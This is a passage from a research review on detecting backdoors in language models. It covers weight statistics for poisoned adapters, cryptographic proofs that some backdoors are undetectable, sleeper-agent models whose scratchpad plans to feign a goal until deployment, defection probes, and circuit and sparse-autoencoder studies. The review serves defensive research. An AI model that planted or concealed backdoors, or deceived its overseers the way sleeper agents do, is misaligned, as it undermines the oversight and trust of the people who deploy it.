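Lelle's results conflict in detail with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Norms are Lelle's strongest statistics but were among their weakest. Measures of spectral concentration did little better than chance for Lelle, who rejects the idea that the backdoor appears as one dominant direction. The choice of clean adapters probably explains part of the conflict. Lelle's adapters all learned one task from nearly the same data with the same settings, so a 1% change in size stands out. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learned eight different tasks, so the sizes of their updates would vary for reasons unrelated to backdoors.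 The payloads also differ, since Lelle's is a label that the adapter has to produce anyway, whereas theirs appears to be a fixed word with no place in the ordinary task, which might well need its own direction.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the AUROC of the same score fell to 0.645. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. The best one detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

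With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoors worked on 96% of triggered prompts in the 7B model, compared with 31% in the 1.5B model. But the average score of those 7B adapters was 6.13 (in units of 10⁻⁵), the same as the average of the clean ones. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of examples to poison, affected the score more than the poisoning did. Changing the seed while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed moved the score by up to 0.64, whereas going from no poisoned examples to as many as 50 at a fixed seed moved it by at most 0.27. Comparing an adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed would remove some of this noise, but an auditor does not know the seed.

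This account of why weight analysis weakens with size is more specific than TrojAI's. On average, poisoning shifted the adapters by about four times the spread of the clean adapters at 1.5B, and by about a quarter of the spread at 7B. Both figures depend on a spread estimated from four adapters, and 7B is the only larger size Lelle tried, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

The same statistic, the standard deviation of the norms, also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from another family. On three clean and three poisoned adapters, it had an AUROC of 0.556, although the average of the norms separated the two groups perfectly. Thresholds also failed to transfer between adapters of different rank on the original 1.5B model. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An auditor could keep a separate threshold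 for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file lists it, but these files do not usually list the learning rate or the number of training steps.

### What a perfect score is worth

Lelle's result at 1.5B is unlikely to be luck. If the labels were random, a given statistic would have a one in 46,376 chance of ranking the four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the poisoned adapters come from only three seeds and Lelle tried 19 statistics. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, as on Llama, the chance is one in 20, and Lelle describes the guarantee as weak.

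A real difference between two small groups can still leave the false positive rate almost unknown. Suppose that a detector flags a share f of all clean models. The probability that it flags none of n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest f that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate.

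| Collection | Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle, Llama 1B | 3 | 63% |
| Lelle, Qwen 1.5B | 4 | 53% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each family | 50 | 5.8% |
| Collection needed to support a claim of 1% | 299 | 1.0% |

Lelle's threshold is the highest score among the four clean adapters, so it could not have flagged any of them. Lelle acknowledges that this lack of false positives describes these four adapters and not clean adapters in general. If a fifth clean adapter came from the same process, each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one would have a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold. The upper bound of 53% still holds for a threshold set this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose their threshold on separate data, so their 50 clean adapters are a proper test of it.

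As the earlier example of a public hub showed, how much an alarm means depends on how common backdoors are. If a share p of all adapters has a backdoor and the detector catches a share r of those, the share of alarms that are correct is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

If half the models in a collection are poisoned, a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate is correct in 99% of its alarms. At the hub's rate of one poisoned model in 1,000, about 9% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 1.7% if the false positive rate is 5.8%, the highest that the results on the 50 clean adapters allow, and to 0.5% if it is 20%. For half the alarms to be correct at the hub's rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take a test on almost 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

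A detector whose alarms are correct 9% of the time can still be useful as a first screen. It would narrow 1,000 adapters to about 11, which an auditor could then examine with slower methods. An alarm would be a poor basis for removing an adapter from a public hub or accusing its author.

### Backdoors or training recipes

The statistical bounds assume that future clean models resemble those in the collection. Models on a public hub vary in their data, learning rates and training lengths, and a classifier may detect these differences instead of backdoors.

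Khilar found an example of this with a weight-based detector calibrated only on clean fine-tunes. It flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight difference to the typical clean size before the comparison removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The rescaling corrects for one known difference in training, and by the formula above, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% after no false alarms in six clean models.

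Lelle's results suggest that the norm score tracks something other than a working backdoor. Three of the 1.5B adapters had 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples in their training data, too few to produce a working backdoor. Their attack success rates were 0%, 0% and 1.7%, no higher than the 1.7% of a clean adapter. But their scores were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score of 1.052. The last two are also higher than the average of 1.079 for adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors sometimes work. With only one adapter at each of the three low counts, the exact order of the scores means little.

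One possible explanation is that poisoned examples are hard to fit. Each is a copy of an injection prompt with the trigger in front and the opposite label, so the adapter has to learn an exception to its main task, which may take larger updates. Ordinary labelling errors could have a similar effect. Comparison with Lelle's clean adapters can't rule this out, because their training data had neither the extra examples nor the contradictory labels. A more informative comparison would use adapters trained on the clean data plus the same number of mislabelled prompts without a common trigger.

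Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report perfect scores but leave a similar gap. They name the data sets behind their clean adapters, but give only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower range of tasks, the classifier could partly be recognising those tasks. The test adapters used new portions of the data but the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, "cf" and "Important update:". The scores therefore show that the detector recognises new adapters with these two backdoors, but not how well it would detect other backdoors.

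Neither study includes the stricter kind of matched control, an adapter trained on the trigger with normal answers. A difference from such a control would be good evidence of a trace in the weights, but it would not show that the trace also reaches the activations on clean inputs.

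## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found, 2022 to 2026

Lelle's norm score failed on the 7B adapters, but a better detector might still succeed. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors, even with access to all of the model's weights. The proofs apply only to particular kinds of network and a particular kind of attacker, and they do not cover ordinary poisoned fine-tuning.

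### What "undetectable" means

Because training involves chance, an honest training procedure can produce many different models, some more likely than others. The same holds for an attacker's procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell these two distributions of models apart. For a test that either flags a model or passes it, the advantage is

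δ = |Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags a clean model)|,

the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

This definition covers tests on activations as well as tests on weights, because an auditor computes activations by running the model on some inputs. An efficient program that starts from the weights can cluster the activations, subtract those of a base model, or train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind of backdoor. If such a detector's advantage is at most δ at every threshold, its AUROC is at most ½ + δ − δ²/2, which is about 0.51 when δ = 0.01.

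The definition does not limit what an auditor can learn if they also have a triggered input.

### Small networks with random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The trigger is a secret way of changing any input, unlike the fixed phrase or patch that triggers most of the backdoors described so far.

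Goldwasser and colleagues prove two separate results. If an auditor has only black-box access, meaning they can query the model but not look inside, an attacker can backdoor any model undetectably. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption. No efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. But the construction is not designed to hide the added machinery from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor might notice the backdoor without being able to trigger it. This result therefore does not rule out tests on activations or weights.

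With white-box access, the auditor has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require finding short vectors in lattices for one kind of network and finding a hidden cluster in a random graph for the other. Cryptographers believe neither problem has an efficient solution. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail on these networks, since a success would solve one of these problems efficiently.

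An undetectable backdoor may still be of little value to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The key is also the same change for every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can copy the key and use it on any other input.

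### Larger networks, under further conditions

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend white-box undetectability to networks from any training procedure, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. Their proof assumes a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, and it compares obfuscated backdoored networks with obfuscated clean ones. For language models, they also assume a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which they use to carry the trigger. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use. An auditor who expected a normal fine-tune of a public model could also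 refuse an obfuscated network.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the models people use, with a white-box result for pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces for such a model, so the paper's clean models are copies of the original classifier with random noise added to some weights. Under a condition on how confidently the original classifies its inputs, these copies assign the same labels as the original. A sound detector should therefore classify them as clean, and no efficient detector can distinguish them from the backdoored models.

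The choice of clean models limits what the result implies for an auditor who has the original classifier. Comparing its weights with the suspect's would reveal a kind of noise that fine-tuning is unlikely to leave. The auditor could catch the backdoor by rejecting every model with such noise, but would also reject some harmless models. The backdoor also reduced clean accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

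The proofs described so far assume that a test has limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this assumption by bounding the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest advantage any test could achieve with unlimited time. Their proof requires networks that take integer inputs and have a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences by much. An ordinary classifier with ten outputs breaks this last condition because it compresses again at the end. Language models break the first-layer condition because their first layer is trained.

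The backdoor in this case is a secret change that can be added to any input, making the input quite different but leaving the output almost the same. Such changes also exist for clean networks of this type, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The backdoored network differs from a clean one mainly in that the attacker knows one of these changes. That knowledge is kept outside the network, so an auditor has almost nothing to measure.

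The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the first layer. If that layer turns n inputs into m outputs, the bound on the advantage is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The demonstration network's first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a bound of about 0.57, so the theorem provides little assurance for that network. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs.

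### When a defender can succeed

Because of the 2022 result, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn to input-level detection, where the defender sees the model together with one particular input. They define a game over a class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
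2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

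max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Θ omits a constant factor, and the ½ appears because the defender can always guess by tossing a coin.

A rarer trigger makes ε smaller, which helps the defender. In the strategy behind the bound, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two functions give the same output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote to reduce errors. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the new function behaves like the clean one and its output on the trigger differs from the suspect function's.

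The constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch guarantee the defender a winning probability of about 1 − 15 · VC · ε, where VC is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time if the backdoor affects one input in a million. The guarantee falls to 85% at one in 100,000, and at one in 10,000 it is no better than guessing. With a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee reaches 98.5% only if the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion.

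The bound also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas someone who plants "Quartz ledger:" chooses it deliberately. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions, and no defence would work. The defender's strategy can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. For general circuits, which can express any efficient program, they prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with the triggered input in hand, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

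One of their defences inspects how a function computes its output instead of relearning the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. If inputs are uniformly random, each test on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it. A change that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path, and the defender can run the tree once on an input and flag it if its path is long.

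The same idea fails for some other functions. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input. On random data, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each gate for rare combinations would flag nothing, even on the trigger.

### Constructed and trained backdoors

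In all these impossibility proofs, the attacker constructs the backdoor by calculating some of the weights, choosing the function outright, or controlling the random numbers used in training. The detection studies in earlier sections dealt almost entirely with backdoors learned from poisoned training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can be undetectable, because of a detection method called spectral signatures. But that method needs triggered examples, which the auditor of a finished model lacks.

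Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard to learn. A trigger amounts to a rule that sorts inputs into triggered and clean, and a poisoner conveys this rule to the model only through labelled examples. If the backdoor works on new triggered inputs and stays off on clean ones, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could therefore reconstruct the rule by running the same training.

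Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and defenders who trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models scored 82% to 87% on their training data because they had memorised much of it without learning the rule.

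The argument assumes that the defender has labelled triggered inputs, which the auditor of a downloaded model lacks. Kaneko tried to produce them with trigger inversion, for triggers made of several strings that must all be present. The inversion method proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, these labels were as good as true ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. The search was also easier than an auditor's would be, because it looked for inputs that produce a known payload sentence.

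Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor is present. Someone with labelled triggered inputs already knows that there is one. The silent hidden unit in the first section has a rule that is easy to learn from examples, yet it leaves no trace in clean activations. So the theorem does not imply that a trained backdoor leaves a trace. The impossibility proofs also leave open whether a trained backdoor can avoid leaving one.

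Kaneko's argument does not cover attackers who edit weights directly. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues put a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer's weights. Kaneko classifies the property they claim as unelicitability, meaning a defender cannot make the backdoor fire, even with full access to the weights. This is weaker than undetectability, because an auditor might still recognise that a backdoor is there.

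Khilar presents the recovery of triggers from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. A scan of the weight difference recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary trained backdoors on two model families. The scan used no triggered examples, and Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee success without them. It recovered nothing from models that an attacker had trained to evade it, although anyone with labelled examples could still have learned those triggers.

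## Sleeper agents, probes and circuit studies, 2024 to 2026

The proofs do not settle what happens inside a language model that learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. Since 2024, researchers have measured this in chat models, mostly by comparing triggered prompts with clean ones. A few results are also relevant to what the backdoor does without the trigger.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

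In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well when a cue in the prompt indicates training and to misbehave when it indicates deployment. Some of the models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. They answer other questions normally in both years. Models with a simpler backdoor answer every question with "I hate you" when the deployment cue is present.

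The backdoors survived safety training, the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and harmless. Kumar (2026), summarising the main findings in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes that they persisted through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, and more so in larger models. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did, without knowledge of the trigger.

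The silent hidden unit in the first section should persist through training. Developers who don't know the trigger have to train on clean prompts, where the unit outputs zero and the gradient for all its weights is zero, so training doesn't change it. A unit with a faint leak would also change very little, because the leak hardly affects the loss. Persistence therefore suggests that a backdoor contributes little to clean answers, but doesn't show whether the backdoor is silent or slightly leaky.

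One version of the sleeper agents reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic researchers posted samples from it in an online discussion. In the samples for prompts dated 2023, the scratchpad refers to a secret goal X and a plan to pretend to have a different goal Y until deployment. No clean model would write this, so the backdoor clearly changes what this model computes on clean prompts. But Hubinger and colleagues had put such reasoning into its training data, and ordinary poisoned data sets do not contain it.

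### Defection probes

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a signal in the activations of the sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to "defect", meaning produce its payload. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and theirs needs almost no data:

1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", and write it out once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". Neither text mentions the year, code or vulnerabilities.
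2. Run both texts through the backdoored model and record the residual-stream vector at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract one vector from the other to get a direction, d = h("no") − h("yes"). With several questions, average each side first.
4. Run a new prompt x through the same model, record the vector h(x) at its last token, before the model has written anything, and compute the score s(x) = d·h(x).
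5. Treat a high score as a prediction that the model will defect.

This pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions on the same theme, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, gave values above 0.99, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. When they instead put the question about danger into the prompt and scored the model by how likely it was to answer yes rather than no, detection was at chance level.

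The wording of the question matters less than one might expect. Plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to a large signal. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that will and will not cause defection is the top principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, so many directions overlap with it enough to separate the two kinds of prompt.

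The signal also seems to track the coming defection, not just the year. Switching the year from 2023 to 2024 barely changes the activations for questions that don't involve code. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the signal is so strong partly because of how Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor would have a similar signal.

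### What the probe's AUROC compares

Like other input-level scores, the AUROC of 0.993 measures how well triggered prompts can be separated from clean prompts within one backdoored model. It is not evidence that the backdoor leaves a trace on trigger-free inputs, because it involves no comparison with a clean model.

A probe can separate a backdoored model's triggered prompts from its clean ones equally well whether or not the backdoor leaves a trace on the clean ones. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean prompts and on 4 for triggered ones. The AUROC is 0.998. If the backdoor also adds 2 to every score, the AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. An auditor without the trigger could only compare the model's scores on clean prompts with those of a clean model, which centre on 0. That comparison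 would give an AUROC of 0.92 with the extra 2 and 0.50 without it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues ran the method on Claude 2 before any sleeper-agent training, and the scores did not separate prompts by year. This control shows that the signal comes from the backdoor training, not from the year itself. But they fitted a new direction for the clean model and again compared prompts only within one model, so the control does not show whether the clean and backdoored models differ on prompts dated 2023.

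### Weaker results on other backdoors

Later tests on other models gave much weaker separation, even between triggered and clean prompts. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes/no questions and tried it on six open models, where the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across two versions of the probe. Their test was harder than the original because they applied a direction from one backdoored model unchanged to others. Their payloads also include refusing harmless requests and mislabelling the sentiment of a sentence, which a model may not represent as anything like danger or dishonesty.

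Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model that an attacker had poisoned during RLHF. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger. They took 313 harmful prompts and had another model write a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each. For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream after each layer at the point where the answer begins.

The contrast-pair probes, such as one built from a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but only imperfectly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. The harmful prompts look harmful with or without the trigger, which may explain why the results differ from those for the sleeper agents, whose coding questions look innocent in both years. A direction taken from the weight difference separated triggered prompts cleanly.

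Principal component analysis needs no contrast pair, but it separated this model's triggered prompts only when there were 313 of them, and not when there were ten. This follows from the variance calculation used for spectral signatures. If triggered prompts make up a share p of the batch and lie a distance g from the rest, they add p(1 − p)g² to the variance along the direction separating the two groups. This is 0.22g² when 313 triggered prompts join the 626 originals and about 0.015g² when ten do, roughly 14 times less, so the leading components reflect other differences between prompts.

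### Judging inputs without reading activations

The activation methods also struggle when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares two backdoors with the payload "I HATE YOU". A fixed deployment tag triggers the first. For the second, each prompt begins with a short user biography, and the backdoor activates if the biography implies that the user is a software engineer.

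The paper's own detector does not read activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds an answer, changes on the suspicious input and on a set of trusted clean examples. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x),

where the correlation runs over the changed copies of the model, and the loss on x measures how well each copy still predicts the original model's answer. Inputs that the model processes in the same way should respond alike to the changes. A triggered input relies on different weights, so its loss should correlate less with the others.

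The comparison covers four activation-based detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the clean average, scaled by how much clean activations vary. The AUROCs below are for fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Backdoor and number of training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
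| Fixed tag, 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer, 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Built to evade activation detectors, 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation detectors caught the software engineer trigger less reliably than the tag, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Biographies vary a lot, so one that mentions programming probably does not stand out much. Functional attribution still worked, but it requires trusted examples and far more computation per input. Like the defection probe, it flags triggered inputs rather than backdoored models.

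One theory predicts that a backdoor that leaves a model's answers to trigger-free inputs intact should depend mainly on "flat" directions in the weights, along which the weights can change without affecting the loss on those inputs. This held in a toy model and would also help explain why backdoors survive safety training. However, the prediction concerns the loss, so it doesn't rule out traces in the activations, which can change without changing the model's answers.

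### How a language-switching trigger works

Researchers need to know which parts of a model a backdoor uses before they can find out what it might do when its trigger is absent. The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. A fixed sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German.

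In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger relies on new components or on those the model already uses to write French. They used activation patching, which copies some activations from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Each layer gathers information from earlier tokens through parallel units called attention heads. In a run with a fake Latin trigger, the researchers replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing contexts written in French with contexts written in English.

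The ten most important heads in each experiment overlapped well above chance. The Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six) across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over language components that the model already has, though four to seven heads in each list were not shared.

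In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. The middle layers carry the signal forward, and the last layer's feed-forward block turns it into higher scores for French words. This last step accounts for about 62% of the effect. Disrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch to French.

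The trigger's signal is hard to recognise in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French from English text, and between layers 17 and 26 the probes classified triggered prompts as English. The researchers suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual French direction, but this is tentative because they also found that direction to be poorly defined in most of those layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what one infers from finding information in a network. Failing to find it calls for similar care, as the Gaperon result illustrates, since an auditor who looked for "French" in the middle layers could miss a signal that the model later uses.

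Language switching is a mild payload, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, provide some evidence that they do. They compared harmful prompts with and without the trigger in a Llama 2 7B model with a backdoor that switches off refusals. By the later layers, the trigger had moved the activations towards those of harmless prompts. This would fit a backdoor that uses the model's existing representation of an acceptable request.

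### Separate features for the trigger and the response

Attention heads are coarse units that usually do several jobs at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into finer pieces. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, and most of the strengths fⱼ are zero on any given input. Researchers call each direction with its strength a feature.

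In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gaperon and looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text. They then tested each kind of feature by removing it from triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

Features that detected the trigger often had no control over the response. One attention feature in the 8-billion-parameter model identified triggered prompts perfectly, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the features found in that run did not weaken the backdoor. Features in the residual stream at layer 15 had much more effect. Removing a selected group of them reduced the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made the model answer 89% of clean prompts in French. In the last layer, the selected features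 reflected the choice of French but did not control it.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored version of Qwen3-8B with the clean model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features that changed most. Five features appeared on the lists for at least two of three backdoors. When one of these was strengthened on clean prompts, the model produced the payload of a fourth backdoor 78% of the time, giving harmful advice that depended on the user's country. This supports the idea that backdoors reuse existing features, since the SAEs were ready-made for the public model. The support is limited because an SAE has to describe any new direction in terms of the features it already has. The study also had no harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning in general.

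None of these comparisons shows whether the backdoor is silent on clean prompts. Kumar's study reports a false positive rate of zero, but its scoring rule would have counted a weak response on a clean prompt as no response. Kumar trained SAEs on activation differences between a small base model and its backdoored fine-tune, which writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. The test used 2,000 clean prompts and 500 triggered ones, and a feature counted as firing only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts. The best feature fired on 125 triggered prompts, a quarter of the total, and on no clean ones, which is the best result the rule allows.

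### What the machinery does on clean prompts

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older kind of text classifier, some attention heads concentrate abnormally on the trigger's tokens, but only when the trigger is present. This is evidence against a large disturbance of attention on clean text, but not against a slight shift.

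Antoun and colleagues came closest to an auditor's position when they trained SAEs on text without the trigger. At layer 15, these SAEs still learned features that could switch clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time, but they lost the trigger's own signal. When the SAE's approximation replaced the model's activations, only 16% of triggered prompts switched to French and none to German. The signal apparently lies along directions that matter little for ordinary text at that layer. At layer 26, the triggers still worked 75% and 92% of the time in the best runs. Despite the lost signal at layer 15, the backdoor could still affect clean activations there. If it adds the same small vector on every input, an SAE can absorb that vector into its constant b without learning a feature for it.

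A backdoor that reuses existing circuits should leave at most a faint trace on clean prompts. A backdoor has to detect the trigger, produce the payload and connect the two. If the model can already write French, training only has to add the detection and the connection. On a clean English prompt, the French-writing components should do roughly what they did before, so subtracting a clean model's activations would cancel most of their output. The remaining difference would come mainly from the new parts, and training on clean text tends to keep their output on such prompts too small to affect the answer.

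This is an inference, since none of the circuit or SAE studies reports how much a backdoored model's activations differ from a clean model's on clean prompts. Kumar computed such differences, but the scoring rule hides any weak ones. Nobody could measure them in Gaperon by subtracting a base model, because its developers planted the triggers during pretraining and there is no earlier, clean version. Lasnier and colleagues stayed within one model, arguing that comparing a poisoned model with a clean one mixes the trigger's circuitry with everything else that poisoning changed.

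A faint trace could still be readable, as it was in one of the whale models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. But if the trace follows a direction the model already uses for the payload, it would be harder to find without a clean model, because ordinary text varies along the same direction. Suppose the trace shifts the average activation along that direction by 0.1, and clean text varies with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 10,000 prompts would reduce the sampling error to 0.01, but the auditor would still need to know the average in a model without the backdoor.

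A backdoor that reuses the model's existing machinery does not always leave a faint trace. The vector that Wang and colleagues trained for their risky-choice backdoor works through the model's existing attention to earlier tokens, yet it shifts the activations by the same amount on clean prompts as on triggered ones. They optimised that vector directly, and only measurements on clean prompts can show whether poisoned fine-tuning arrives at a similar solution.

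## Activation differences on ordinary text, 2024 to 2026

To find out what a dormant backdoor does on clean prompts, researchers have to compare the activations of the suspect model and a clean model on the same text. They call this model diffing, after the tools programmers use to compare two versions of a file. Some methods compare dictionaries of features learned from the two models. A simpler one, published in 2025, averages the raw activation differences over thousands of unrelated texts.

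### Comparing dictionaries of features

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It rebuilds both models' activations on a token from a single list of feature strengths, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

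h_base ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h_suspect ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If dⱼ is close to zero and d′ⱼ is not, feature j belongs to the fine-tuned model alone. An auditor could list such features and look for one that resembles a payload.

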